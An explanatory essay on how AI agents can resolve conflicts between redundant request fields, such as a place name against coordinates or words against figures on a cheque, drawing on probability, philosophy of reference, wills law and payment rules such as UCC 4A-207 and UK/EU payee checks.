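# How AI agents should resolve conflicts between redundant fields in a request

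## What it means for two fields to disagree

Requests to AI agents often describe one thing in two ways. A delivery form might give a place name and coordinates, and a booking might give a date and a weekday. Usually both descriptions fit the same thing, but sometimes no single place or day matches both, and the agent has to decide what to do with the request.

A person asks an agent to send a parcel to "Cambridge, Massachusetts", but the request also includes the coordinates 52.2053, 0.1218, which are in Cambridge, England. The agent cannot determine the right destination from the two values alone, because it depends on how each value got into the request.

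### Where the values came from

Suppose the person typed the name, and software then looked up the coordinates from the word "Cambridge", dropping the state. This kind of lookup, called geocoding, often finds several matching places, and there are also Cambridges in Ontario and Tasmania. ArcGIS's *Geocoding tools*, a list of mapping functions for agents, includes one that takes a place name and returns candidate matches with coordinates. A program that keeps only the top candidate can easily keep the wrong one. The place lookup in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* accepts the user's country code and favors results in that country, so an American living in England might well get the English city. In this case the parcel belongs in Massachusetts, because the coordinates were derived incorrectly from the name the person typed.

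Now suppose the person dropped a pin on a map of Cambridge, England. The app looked up the nearest town, got "Cambridge", and completed the name from a list of American cities. The person chose the pin, so the parcel should go to England.

Software can also produce an address and coordinates that disagree. In *Wrong yet Confident*, Padilla (2026) tested a mapping service on 24,501 points in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, where a food-aid programme had made deliveries. Padilla used the service to look up the address of each point, then the coordinates of that address, and measured the distance between the original point and the result. The distance was more than 10 kilometres in 30 cases, and all 30 addresses had the service's strongest label for match precision. The test can't show which of the two lookups failed, but developers whose apps write an address next to a pin have no reason to trust that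 label.

In another version the coordinates read 42.3736, 71.1097. Longitudes west of Greenwich are negative, and Cambridge, Massachusetts lies at about −71.11. Without the minus sign, the point moves to Central Asia, near the border between Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The name gives the right city, but the coordinates, once the sign is restored, give a point to within about ten metres. An agent that discards them may lose the more precise description of where the door is.

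The name is more reliable when software looked up the coordinates, and the coordinates are more reliable when the person dropped the pin. The request is identical either way. Suppose an agent sees only the two values, never asks, and sends the parcel to Massachusetts, the named location, in a share *p* of cases. It errs in a share 1 − *p* of the cases where software looked up the coordinates, and in a share *p* of the cases where the person dropped a pin. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is, so lowering one raises the other. Knowing which situation is more common helps the agent be right more often overall, but it can't make the agent always right in both.

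Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a closely related result for agents that search records. Suppose one database holds a single record that fits the request, another holds two, and every search the agent can run returns the same results from both. Then the agent is equally likely to act without asking first with either database. If the search results differ slightly, the two probabilities can differ by at most as much as the results do.

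The *target* is the thing a request is about, such as a place, person, account, file, date or object. *Redundant fields* are two or more parts of a request that each identify the same target. *Provenance* is how a field got its value. The person may have typed it or picked it on a map, software may have filled it in, or someone may have copied it from a record. A *derived field* is one that software computed from another field, like the coordinates looked up from "Cambridge". The *intent-bearing field* is the one whose value is the best evidence of what the person meant in this request. Whether a name or a set of coordinates is intent-bearing or derived depends on the request.

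Dates can conflict in the same way. "Friday 12 May 2027" is impossible because 12 May 2027 is a Wednesday. Changing any one part can fix it, giving, for example, Wednesday 12 May, Friday 14 May, Friday 12 March, or Friday 12 May 2028. Someone who wanted the end of the week and misread a calendar meant the 14th, while someone who copied the date from an invitation and added the weekday from memory meant the 12th. An agent can detect this conflict with only a calendar, but detecting the one in the Cambridge request requires checking the coordinates against a map.

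### Agents, tool calls and why requests carry the same thing twice

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, describes agent systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". The model acts by calling tools. In the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting models to outside software, a tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema that lists the inputs it expects. A tool call names the tool and fills in those inputs. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) calls a tool named get_weather with the location "Seattle, WA". A call to book a courier might have one input for the place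 name and two more for latitude and longitude, so the name and the coordinates could refer to different places.

Those inputs may also come from the model itself, which is a less welcome source. Under the grading instructions in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test of AI travel agents, it is a serious fault for a model to supply coordinates that came from neither the conversation nor a tool. Graders also assess whether the model checks, corrects or follows up when coordinates do not match the location. The Cambridge parcel is a made-up example, but evaluators already look for this kind of conflict.

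One reason to send the same information in two fields is that different readers need different forms. A driver can use an address, while routing software needs coordinates. The same split exists between machines. The Model Context Protocol has programs copy certain values from the body of a tool call into its header, which network equipment can read without opening the rest. A database tool can have its region, such as "us-west1", copied this way so that equipment along the route can pass the call to the right data centre. According to the proposal behind this rule, equipment might route by one value while the server executes the other, so servers that read the body have to compare the two and reject a mismatch.

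Redundancy also catches errors. If a typo changed a date to a random other date, the stated weekday would not match the new date about six times in seven. An error of exactly one week would always go undetected. Similarly, a shop may ask for an email address, a name and a postcode because a stranger is less likely to have all three.

A sender may also supply the same content as both structured data and text, because some older programs can read only text. The Model Context Protocol, for example, recommends that a tool returning structured content also return it as text.

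A second field can also clarify a vague first one. Many towns are named Cambridge, but adding the coordinates 52.2053, 0.1218 shows which one is meant. Deleting every redundant field would remove this information.

### What separates a conflict from its neighbours

Redundant fields *conflict* when no single target fits all of them, allowing for whatever small differences count as agreement. If exactly one target fits them all, the request is sound.

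Most research on unclear requests concerns the opposite problem, too little information. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, divides this problem into semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings, and underspecification, where a critical detail is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) applies a similar split to the goal, context and constraints of a task, which gives six kinds of problem. A parcel with no address is an example of underspecification, and the agent can't fix it by choosing between fields because neither contains an address.

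A single vague description that fits several targets is closer to a conflict and easier to mistake for one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a request to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when the records hold two. That description fits two targets, whereas the full Cambridge request has two descriptions and no target that fits both. More detail helps with the Silva request, but each field in the Cambridge request is already specific. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) grades instructions by "target certainty", meaning how uniquely they identify the object to act on. Either half of the parcel request would do well on that scale, and the conflict appears only when someone reads them together.

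*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a true conflict between redundant fields as a case where a customer gives two credentials and the agent finds a record that matches only one of them, such as the right email address with the wrong name. The benchmark distinguishes this from false beliefs about the world (a customer wants a tariff calculated on the premise that sushi comes from Korea) and from out-of-date records that clash with newer ones. Unlike with most parcels, the person who gives a wrong name may be an impostor, so the agent has to determine who is speaking as well as which account they mean.

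Instructions can also conflict because they come from different people. *User as Code* (2026) describes a woman whose mother and husband each tell her agent to send the same $15,000 transfer to a different bank. Resolving this conflict requires deciding whose instruction counts, and the agent blocks the transfer and asks the woman herself. Ranking people doesn't help with the parcel, because only one person made the request and the other field was filled in by an app, which has no preferences to consider.

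Disagreement between redundant fields also differs from a conflict between goals that cannot all be met. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate phone screens with instructions such as pressing the delete button to save a file. The correct response throughout the test is to stop, because following one part of such an instruction means giving up something else the person asked for. An agent that drops a wrong pair of coordinates gives up nothing the person wanted, provided it drops the right field. Following one field therefore deserves serious consideration when redundant fields disagree, though following one part of the delete-button instruction would make little sense.

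### How much difference counts

Two fields rarely match exactly, even when nothing is wrong. Another common centre point for Cambridge, England is 52.2050, 0.1225, about 60 metres from the coordinates in the parcel request. A *tolerance* is how far two fields may differ and still count as agreeing. With a tolerance of 500 metres, these two points agree, but the coordinates still conflict with a location in Massachusetts, 5,260 kilometres away.

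The right tolerance for distance depends on what the fields describe. Padilla's scale, built for household deliveries, counts a shift of up to 50 metres as high accuracy, up to 200 metres as degraded, up to 2 kilometres as critical, and anything larger as a silent failure. These thresholds suit a street address but work badly for a city name, because a city is an area. Cambridge, England covers about 41 square kilometres, and a circle with a radius of 500 metres around its centre takes in less than 2 per cent of that. An agent that used this circle as its limit would raise a false alarm for nearly every house in the city. Checking whether the point lies inside the city boundary works better than widening the tolerance, since at 5 kilometres the centres of Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts would count as the same place.

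Text and numbers need tolerances too. The conflict checker in *AMA* (2026), a memory system for agents, has instructions to ignore differences in wording alone, so "Cambridge, MA" would not conflict with "Cambridge, Massachusetts". The Model Context Protocol proposal has servers compare whole numbers by value, so 42.0 and 42 agree. Some dates that seem to conflict agree once converted to the same time zone, since 11 p.m. on a Thursday in Massachusetts is already Friday in England. Lyu and colleagues avoided borderline cases by making the false names clearly unlike the true ones, so their test provides little evidence of how agents treat "Jon" and "John".

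### What an agent can do about it

Once a difference exceeds the tolerance, the agent has these options:

- It can follow one field and ignore the other, perhaps under a *precedence rule*, a rule fixed in advance that says which field governs when fields conflict.
- It can look for more evidence, such as the person's earlier orders or a log of how the app filled in the form.
- It can act on its best guess with *disclosure*, which means telling the person about the conflict and the choice while there is still time to undo the act (for a parcel, before the courier collects it).
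- It can ask the person which target is right, at some cost in time and attention.
- It can choose *refusal*, which means not acting and saying why, or returning an error when the request came from another program.

*Silent resolution* means acting on one field without telling the person that the fields conflicted. To the person, it looks the same as not noticing the conflict. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents given vague questions, sorts their behaviour into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of recognition. Even a careful silent choice would fall into the last group. Zhao and colleagues' standard for acting on a doubtful claim allows silence if what the agent has observed settles the claim, for example if a log shows that software looked up the coordinates from the word "Cambridge" alone. Otherwise the agent needs the person's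 answer or has to disclose the doubt in time.

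## Following the field that shows what the person meant

An agent that follows one field and drops the other should follow the one that shows what the person meant. If someone sends a parcel delivery request with the wrong coordinates, they still want the parcel to reach the place they had in mind.

An agent that sees only the two values can't always be right. If it also knows where each value came from, it can send the parcel to Massachusetts when the person typed the name and to England when the person dropped a pin.

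### Meaning one thing and describing another

A person can mean one thing while describing it wrongly. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), Keith Donnellan imagined a party guest who sees an interesting-looking man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, so the description is false, but the question is still about that man, and anyone who knows him can answer it.

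Donnellan called this the referential use of a description. The speaker already has someone in mind and uses the description to help the listener find him. In the attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. Suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party and asks who the man is. The chairman has no particular person in mind, so if every glass in the room contains water, his question has no answer.

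Donnellan applied the same distinction to orders, which makes his paper useful for agents. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table", and there is no book on the table but there is one beside it. The listener can bring that book, which may well be the one the speaker meant, and ask whether it is. But if the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should ever be put, only a book that is actually on the table will do.

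Most requests to deliver, book or pay for something resemble the first order, because the person has a target in mind and the fields are ways of finding it. But someone who asks an agent to cancel "the 3 p.m. meeting with Dana" may need 3 p.m. free for a doctor's appointment. In that case, if the 3 p.m. meeting is with Lee and Dana's is at 4, the time matters more than the name, even if the person was thinking of Dana while typing.

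Saul Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, drew a more general distinction. Two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?", and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their shared language, "Jones" names Jones, so Jones is the semantic referent, but the speaker's referent is Smith. Kripke defined the speaker's referent as the object the speaker wants to talk about on that occasion and believes to be the semantic referent. The two referents differ when that belief is false, as it is here.

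Kripke argued against the idea that Donnellan's examples reveal a second meaning in phrases like "the man drinking a martini". He imagined a language in which, by stipulation, such a phrase refers only to something that fits it. People speaking that language would still mistake water for gin and use the phrase to ask about the man drinking the water. The mistake therefore can't show that English works differently from the imaginary language. An agent with a parcel to send doesn't need to decide who is right, because on both accounts the guest at the party meant the man with the water.

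The choice is easier with derived fields than in either philosopher's examples. The guest chose the words "drinking a martini", and the two onlookers chose the name "Jones". But when software looks up coordinates from a typed name, the person never uses the coordinates to refer to anything and may never see them. An agent that follows the name is therefore following the only description the person gave.

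### The same idea in the law of wills

Courts face a similar problem with wills, because the writer is dead by the time the will takes effect. Lawyers have a maxim, *falsa demonstratio non nocet*, which means that a false description does no harm if it is clear what the writer meant. The rule comes from Roman law. In one example from the *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian, a man bequeaths his slave Stichus, whom he describes as born in his household, although he had actually bought him. The legacy is still valid, because there is no doubt about which slave he meant.

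In *Patch v. White* (1886), the US Supreme Court had to interpret a will in which a man left his brother lot 6 in square 403 of Washington, D.C., with the improvements on it. The man didn't own that lot, and it had no improvements. He did own lot 3 in square 406, which had a house on it, and he had left his other lots to other people. The Court gave the brother lot 3 in square 406 because the description, without the false numbers, still identified one lot that the man owned and could give away. The mistake was also easy to make, since swapping the 6 and the 3 turns one description into the other.

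The maxim applies only when the intended thing is clear, and judges disagree about what evidence they may use to identify it. The *Patch* decision drew a dissent, and sixteen years earlier, in *Kurtz v. Hibner* (1870), the Supreme Court of Illinois refused to hear evidence that a will gave the wrong section number for a piece of land, reasoning that courts may not rewrite a will. An agent can usually ask the person what they meant, which a court interpreting a will can't do, so the agent has less excuse for acting when the evidence is close.

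### Tracing each field to its source

To apply this idea to a request, an agent needs a way to find the intent-bearing field. It can ask five questions:

1. Who or what set each field? A log may show that the person typed the name and that software added the coordinates. Sometimes the agent called the lookup tool itself, in which case its own record of the task contains the answer.
2. Which field did the person change last? Someone who moves house may edit the text of a saved address while the app keeps the old coordinates. The edited text is then better evidence of where the person lives now. Only changes by the person count here, because an app that refreshes its coordinates every night will always have made the most recent change.
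3. Did software compute one field from the other? The agent can run the lookup again. If "Cambridge" returns exactly 52.2053, 0.1218, the coordinates probably came from a lookup, because a pin placed at random in the city would match those four decimal places about once in 540,000 tries. (Pins cluster in busy places, and some apps move a pin to the nearest town centre, so a match is not proof.)
4. Which field fits the rest of the request? A recipient with an American phone number and a price quoted for delivery within the United States both support Massachusetts.
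5. Would one small slip explain the conflict? In the version with the coordinates 42.3736, 71.1097, restoring one minus sign moves the point from Central Asia to the right Cambridge. A point chosen at random on the globe would come within ten metres of that mirror image less than once in a trillion tries, so coincidence is not a serious rival.

The fourth question needs care because other fields in the request may also be derived. Suppose the app looked up the English coordinates from the word "Cambridge", then used them to fill in a British postcode, a time zone and a small map. Four items now support England, and only the typed name supports Massachusetts. An agent that counted the items on each side would send the parcel to England because of a single wrong lookup.

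The answers can also conflict. For example, the person may have typed the name, while every earlier order on the account went to England. The agent needs some probability to weigh one answer against another.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each target after the agent has seen both fields:

P(target | both fields) ∝ P(target) × P(field 1 | target) × P(field 2 | target, field 1)

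The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(target) is the prior, the probability of that target before the agent looks at the two fields. The second factor is the probability that field 1 would have its value if that were the target. The third is the probability that field 2 would have its value, given that target and the value of field 1. The agent multiplies the three factors for each possible target, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

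In the parcel request, field 1 is the typed name "Cambridge, Massachusetts" and field 2 is the coordinates in England. If the two cities are equally likely beforehand, the priors cancel. In this example, which uses invented rates, someone who wants Massachusetts types "Cambridge, Massachusetts" 99 per cent of the time, and someone who wants England types it by mistake 0.1 per cent of the time. The coordinates are in the right city 97 per cent of the time and in the other city 3 per cent of the time.

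| Target | Typed name | Coordinates in England | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.0297 |
| England | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.00097 |

The odds are about 31 to 1 in favour of Massachusetts, a probability of 97 per cent. The coordinates are usually right, but the name is much stronger evidence, because people who want a city in another country rarely type a state's name by accident.

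This calculation gives the coordinates too much weight because it treats them as a separate report about where the person wants the parcel. The software only had the word "Cambridge", so it was equally likely to return the English city whichever city the person wanted. Suppose it returns the English city 60 per cent of the time. The last factor is then 0.6 for both targets and cancels, and the odds become 0.99 to 0.001, or 990 to 1. A derived field adds little independent evidence because its value depends on the field it came from, which the agent has already counted.

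A derived field can still add some information. For example, Google's place lookup can favor results in the user's country, so an English result may suggest that the person was in England, which makes an English delivery somewhat more likely. Old coordinates may also reflect what the person typed before editing the name. Such evidence could lower the odds below 990 to 1, and 31 to 1 is a cautious figure for a lookup that provides only a little of it.

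For the dropped pin, the roles reverse. Let field 1 be the pin in England and field 2 the name that software added. Someone who wants England puts the pin there 99 per cent of the time, and someone who wants Massachusetts does so once in a thousand times. The software adds the wrong city's name 3 per cent of the time. The score for England is now 0.99 × 0.03 and the score for Massachusetts is 0.001 × 0.97, so the odds are 31 to 1 in favour of England. With these rates, an agent that knows where each value came from is wrong about 3 per cent of the time in each situation. An agent that sees only the values can't tell the two situations apart, because the values are the same in both, so its error rates for the two add up to 100 per cent.

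The prior can outweigh this evidence. If the customer's earlier orders made England 50 times as likely as Massachusetts before the request arrived, England would lead by about 1.6 to 1 despite the typed name. Whether a lead is large enough to justify sending the parcel depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### What developers tell their models

In their published guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to pay attention to intent. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with one from a higher authority, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it is "suspected to be mistaken". Models should typically ignore instructions that don't apply. On this reading, a model with good reason to think the coordinates are a lookup error may ignore them and follow the name.

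The rule about later messages is similar to checking which field the person changed last, but it doesn't help when both fields arrive in the same message. OpenAI's ranking of authority has a similar gap. It gives text in the user's message authority as instructions, but not tool output. If an app fills in the coordinates before sending the form, they may reach the model as part of the user's message, even though the user never wrote them.

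In the same document, OpenAI also asks models to take special care when contradictory information suggests that the user "mistyped or misremembered something", and when it is unclear where an instruction came from. In both situations the model should lean towards asking before it takes any potentially costly action. A model that concludes the coordinates are probably wrong may therefore still have reason to check before it pays a courier.

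OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in an AI newsletter post, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and found that the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions prevail, was fundamentally unchanged. A passage he quotes from the revision warns that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of theirs.

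The revision also has several new pages on context. According to Mowshowitz, a model should use what it knows about a user's history but should not let that history override the details of a request. In the parcel case, the agent could use earlier orders to help choose between the two cities, but it could not send the parcel to a third address just because most earlier parcels went there.

When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can. An agent can give a weather forecast for each Cambridge, but it can't send one parcel to both. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to difficult cases. A parcel with two plausible destinations and no record of how the form was filled in would be a difficult case.

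The revision moves the section on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which users can't change, to one they can explicitly override. That section of the 2025 text called for special care in certain situations, including when information was contradictory. A user who ships hundreds of parcels a day might now have more freedom to tell an agent to settle such conflicts by itself.

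*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks the AI model Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. For the parcel, printing both destinations on the label would be too literal, and picking a third address because it seemed more sensible would be too liberal.

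Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution gives no threshold for genuine ambiguity, so it doesn't settle whether odds of 31 to 1 would count. Anthropic also says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", so an agent that stopped over every mismatch between a name and a set of coordinates would have to justify the delay.

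### Where the reasoning can fail

An agent that looks for intent may invent one. Suppose the parcel contains a birthday present, and the agent finds messages showing that the person's sister lives in Leeds and has a birthday that week. It could argue plausibly for sending the parcel to Leeds, which matches neither field. Both developers warn against such overreach. An agent can reduce the risk by considering only targets that fit at least one field, either as written or after one small correction. That rules out Leeds, but the agent could still choose the wrong Cambridge because of something it inferred about the sister. If it tells the person what it chose and why, they have a chance to object.

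The most serious practical difficulty is that an agent often can't tell where a value came from, because many requests arrive as plain values with no record of who set them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Records can also be wrong. For example, a browser can autofill an old address, and a form may log it as something the person typed.

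Even a little doubt about where each field came from makes the agent less sure which city the person meant. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the person typed the name and software looked up the coordinates, and otherwise thinks the person dropped a pin. With the earlier rates, the probability of Massachusetts is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 88 per cent. If the agent is only 70 per cent sure, it falls to 69 per cent. If both histories are equally likely, it is 50 per cent, and tracing the source hasn't helped the agent choose between the two cities.

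The policy is strongest when the agent has a reliable record of how the fields were produced, which is more common than it might seem. An agent that looks up the coordinates for a typed name and passes them to a courier has created the derived field itself, so it only needs to keep track of what it did. But when a form comes from someone else's app, the agent may only know how often each kind of field is wrong in general.

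Another danger is that a clever model can find a plausible explanation for an error in either field. For example, "Friday 12 May 2027" is impossible because that date is a Wednesday. The person may have meant Wednesday the 12th, Friday the 14th, or Friday the 21st with the digits swapped. Each explanation involves one ordinary slip, so the question about small slips doesn't help the model choose between them.

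The formula helps here because it makes the agent score the other explanations as well as the first one it thought of. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the three dates are equally likely beforehand and no others are possible. People give the wrong weekday once in 50 dates, and each of the six wrong weekdays is equally common, so they write Friday for Wednesday once in 300. They swap the digits of 21 once in 500, and write 12 for 14 once in 1,000. After rounding, the probabilities are 53 per cent for the 12th, 32 per cent for the 21st and 16 per cent for the 14th.

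So the best explanation is barely more likely than not, however convincing it sounds on its own. Which explanation is best also depends on the assumed error rates. If people give the wrong weekday once in 100 dates instead of once in 50, the probability of the 12th falls to 36 per cent and the 21st becomes the most likely date, at 43 per cent. An agent that made up its own error rates could reach either date with a calculation that looked just as careful, so the rates have to come from counts of real mistakes.

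## Following a fixed order of precedence

An agent that weighs the evidence for each request can reach a different answer by changing one assumed error rate. A precedence rule prevents this because someone decides which field to follow before the request arrives.

Suppose a courier publishes a rule that coordinates override the place name. A parcel marked "Cambridge, Massachusetts" with coordinates in England then goes to England, even if the coordinates came from a bad lookup. The rule may still be worth having, because predictable mistakes can do less harm in total than unpredictable ones.

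### Why predictability is worth some errors

Several programs often handle the same request. An agent may buy the postage while the courier's software prints the label. Suppose each program infers separately which Cambridge the person meant, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They choose different cities in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent, of cases, so the agent sometimes pays for delivery within the United States while the label has an English address. If both follow the same rule, they always choose the same city, even when it's the wrong one. Web standards contain similar rules, such as those for messages whose headers give two conflicting lengths.

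A rule is also quick to apply and easy to audit. Anyone with the two values and the rule can work out where the parcel should have gone. A language model that weighs the evidence may give different answers to the same request on different runs, and its explanation may not help an auditor predict its next answer.

People can also adapt to a published rule. A shop that knows the courier goes by coordinates has a reason to check the pin before it pays, which makes the pin better evidence of what the shop wants. The shop also knows who pays if the pin is wrong. The rule has neither effect if the shop hasn't heard of it or can't see the coordinates.

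### Words over figures on a cheque

A cheque usually states the amount twice, once in words and once in figures. If the two differ, "words prevail over numbers" under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-114*, so a cheque marked "one hundred dollars" and "$1,000" is for $100. This rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model set of commercial laws that US states enact as their own statutes.

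The traditional reason for letting words override figures is that people make fewer mistakes with words. John Marius, a London notary, wrote in a seventeenth-century guide to bills of exchange that a person is more likely to slip when writing a figure than a word. An extra zero turns $100 into $1,000 without looking odd, but "one hundrd dollars" still means a hundred. Words are also harder to alter. A forger can turn $100 into $1,100 with one pen stroke, but turning "one hundred" into "eleven hundred" requires rewriting a word.

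Bank staff can apply the rule without knowing anything about the customer. In *UCC Check Presentment*, Burnett explains it to a bank employee. At the employee's previous workplace, staff wrote the amount they had used above the figures, in red ink, so that the next person to handle the cheque could see at once how it had been read.

The same section of the code ranks handwriting above typing, and typing above print. This ranking depends on the source of the text. A printer produces the form before anyone knows what the transaction will be, while the person writing on it has this particular payment in mind. The ranking can conflict with the rule that words prevail over figures. If someone types the amount in words and writes a different amount by hand in figures, the handwriting rule selects the figures and the words rule selects the words. The section doesn't rank one rule above the other,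 so a developer who borrows the idea should put every combination into a single order.

Words can also be wrong. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* describes a dispute over a loan document that gave the principal as "one million seven thousand" dollars in words and $1,700,000 in figures. Someone probably left out the word "hundred". The court held that the words prevailed and refused to consider evidence from outside the document, so the principal was $693,000 less than the figures stated.

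### Account numbers over names in a bank transfer

When the name and account number in an electronic payment order identify different people, the UCC favours the number. This rule is in section 4A-207, which the New York State Senate publishes among the state's statutes as *Misdescription of Beneficiary*.

Suppose a bakery owes Miller Flour $20,000. Its payment order gives Miller Flour's name but the number of an account that belongs to someone called Hall. The payment goes through these steps:

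1. The bakery's bank sends the order to Hall's bank. If the number belongs to no account, Hall's bank can't accept the order and the payment fails.
2. The number does belong to an account, so Hall's bank may credit Hall, unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. It has no duty to compare them.
3. The bakery's bank has now passed the money on, so the loss falls on either the bakery or its bank. If the bakery proves that Hall had no right to the money, it doesn't have to cover the payment.
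4. The bakery loses that protection if its bank proves it gave notice, before accepting the order, that the receiving bank might pay by number alone. A record that the bakery signed beforehand is enough proof.
5. Whichever of them bears the loss can try to recover the money from Hall under the law of mistake and restitution. If Hall has spent it or sent it abroad, that right may be worth little.

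The result changes if Hall's bank knows about the conflict or pays by name. The payment then counts only if the bakery owed the recipient money and meant to pay them. Otherwise the bank hasn't validly accepted the order and generally bears the loss.

The claim that losses fall where people expect depends partly on the notice requirement. A customer who never learned that the name might be ignored has little reason to check the number with special care, and the statute puts that customer's loss on the bank that failed to give notice.

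### What counts as knowing about a conflict

The receiving bank's protection depends on what it knows, and in *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025) a US appeals court had to decide what counts as knowing. In 2018, scammers posing as Olympic Steel emailed Studco, a metal fabricator that had long bought from Olympic, and asked it to pay into a new account. The account was at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia, and belonged to an individual whom the scammers had also fooled. Studco didn't phone Olympic to check. It sent four payments totalling more than $550,000, each with Olympic's name and the individual's account number, and the money soon went abroad.

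The credit union's software produced hundreds to thousands of warnings about mismatched names every day, and nobody read them, according to Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*. The trial court ruled for Studco, reasoning that the credit union would have found the mismatch with due diligence. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed, so the credit union owed Studco nothing. It held that a bank "knows" about a conflict only if an individual employee actually knows about it, so a court can't combine what different employees knew or count what they should have discovered.

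When Studco asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), in *Brief in Opposition*, argued for the credit union that almost all such warnings are immaterial. A name in the form "John X" instead of "X, John" was enough to trigger one, and each warning appeared only after the credit union had accepted the deposit. The network that carried Studco's payments handled 30 billion payments in 2022, and they argued that reviewing every mismatch by hand would bring the economy to a halt.

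In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Eldridge, Patel and Jaworski (2025) said that Studco's case didn't rest on unread warnings alone. They cited at least twelve highly suspicious in-person interactions and at least 33 reviews of the account, some of them part of an investigation by the credit union's director of compliance. They argued that an organisation should count as knowing what reasonable diligence would have brought to the right employee. They pointed to two decisions in which another appeals court had considered due diligence, but the banks won both cases because the court accepted that using automated systems that ignored names was a reasonable routine.

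One of the three Fourth Circuit judges, James Wynn, thought the evidence could support an inference that an employee knew about the mismatch before the last two payments. He still agreed with the outcome because he read the statute as requiring Studco to seek its money from its own bank. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stands (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2025).

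The ruling keeps the rule predictable, but it gives banks an incentive to leave warnings unread, because they keep their protection if they do and may lose it if an employee reads one. Developers could create the same incentive for AI agents by rewarding them for never comparing two fields. An agent that has noticed a conflict resembles an employee who has read the warning, so it has little excuse for relying on a rule meant for banks that don't know. It is less clear whether the agent's knowledge would count in law, since the Fourth Circuit asked what an individual employee knew.

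### Checking the name before the money moves

Banks in the UK and the European Union still pay by account number, but they now compare the name first and tell the payer the result. The UK service, Confirmation of Payee, began in 2020. The payer enters a name, an account number and a sort code, which identifies the bank and branch. Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025) lists four possible results:

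| Result | What the payer learns |
| --- | --- |
| Match | The name and account type match the account |
| Close match | The name is close, and the bank shows the actual name on the account |
| No match | The name differs from the one on the account |
| Unavailable | The bank couldn't check, for example because of a timeout or because the account doesn't exist |

After a mismatch, the bank explains the risk and the payer can still choose to go ahead.

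The EU version, called verification of payee, became mandatory for payment providers in the euro area on 9 October 2025, for both instant and standard transfers, according to PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the provider to make the check, at no extra charge, before it lets the payer authorise the transfer. If the names almost match, the provider shows the payer the name on the account, and the payer decides whether to go ahead. The regulation's examples of near matches include missing accents, different transliterations, and everyday names that differ from those on formal documents. A payer who gets a mismatch warning may ignore it, and businesses that submit payments in batches may opt out of the checks.

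A provider has to refund the payer if its failure to check correctly leads to a misdirected payment, but it is not liable if it checks correctly and the payer then sends money to the wrong account number. The payer therefore takes on the risk of an incorrect number after a warning about that particular payment, which is much better notice than a clause in an account agreement.

UK law also treats a payment as correct if it reaches the account number the payer gave. But rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers whom scammers trick into sending a payment, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank owes its half whether or not an employee knew about a mismatch, so it has a reason, which 1st Advantage lacked, to look for suspicious accounts.

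The available figures suggest that the checks help, but don't show how much fraud they prevent. The rate of claims that UK banks sent to recover misdirected payments fell by 53 per cent after the service began, although other changes may explain part of the fall. The Scottish Government (2025), which runs a payment service for public bodies, found that 12 per cent of its "no match" results in 2025 came from accounts that didn't exist. Correcting those payments saved about 60 hours of staff time. The government also estimated that about 5 per cent of all its checks should prompt an inquiry into possible fraud, but this estimate counts suspicious results and gives little indication of how many were frauds.

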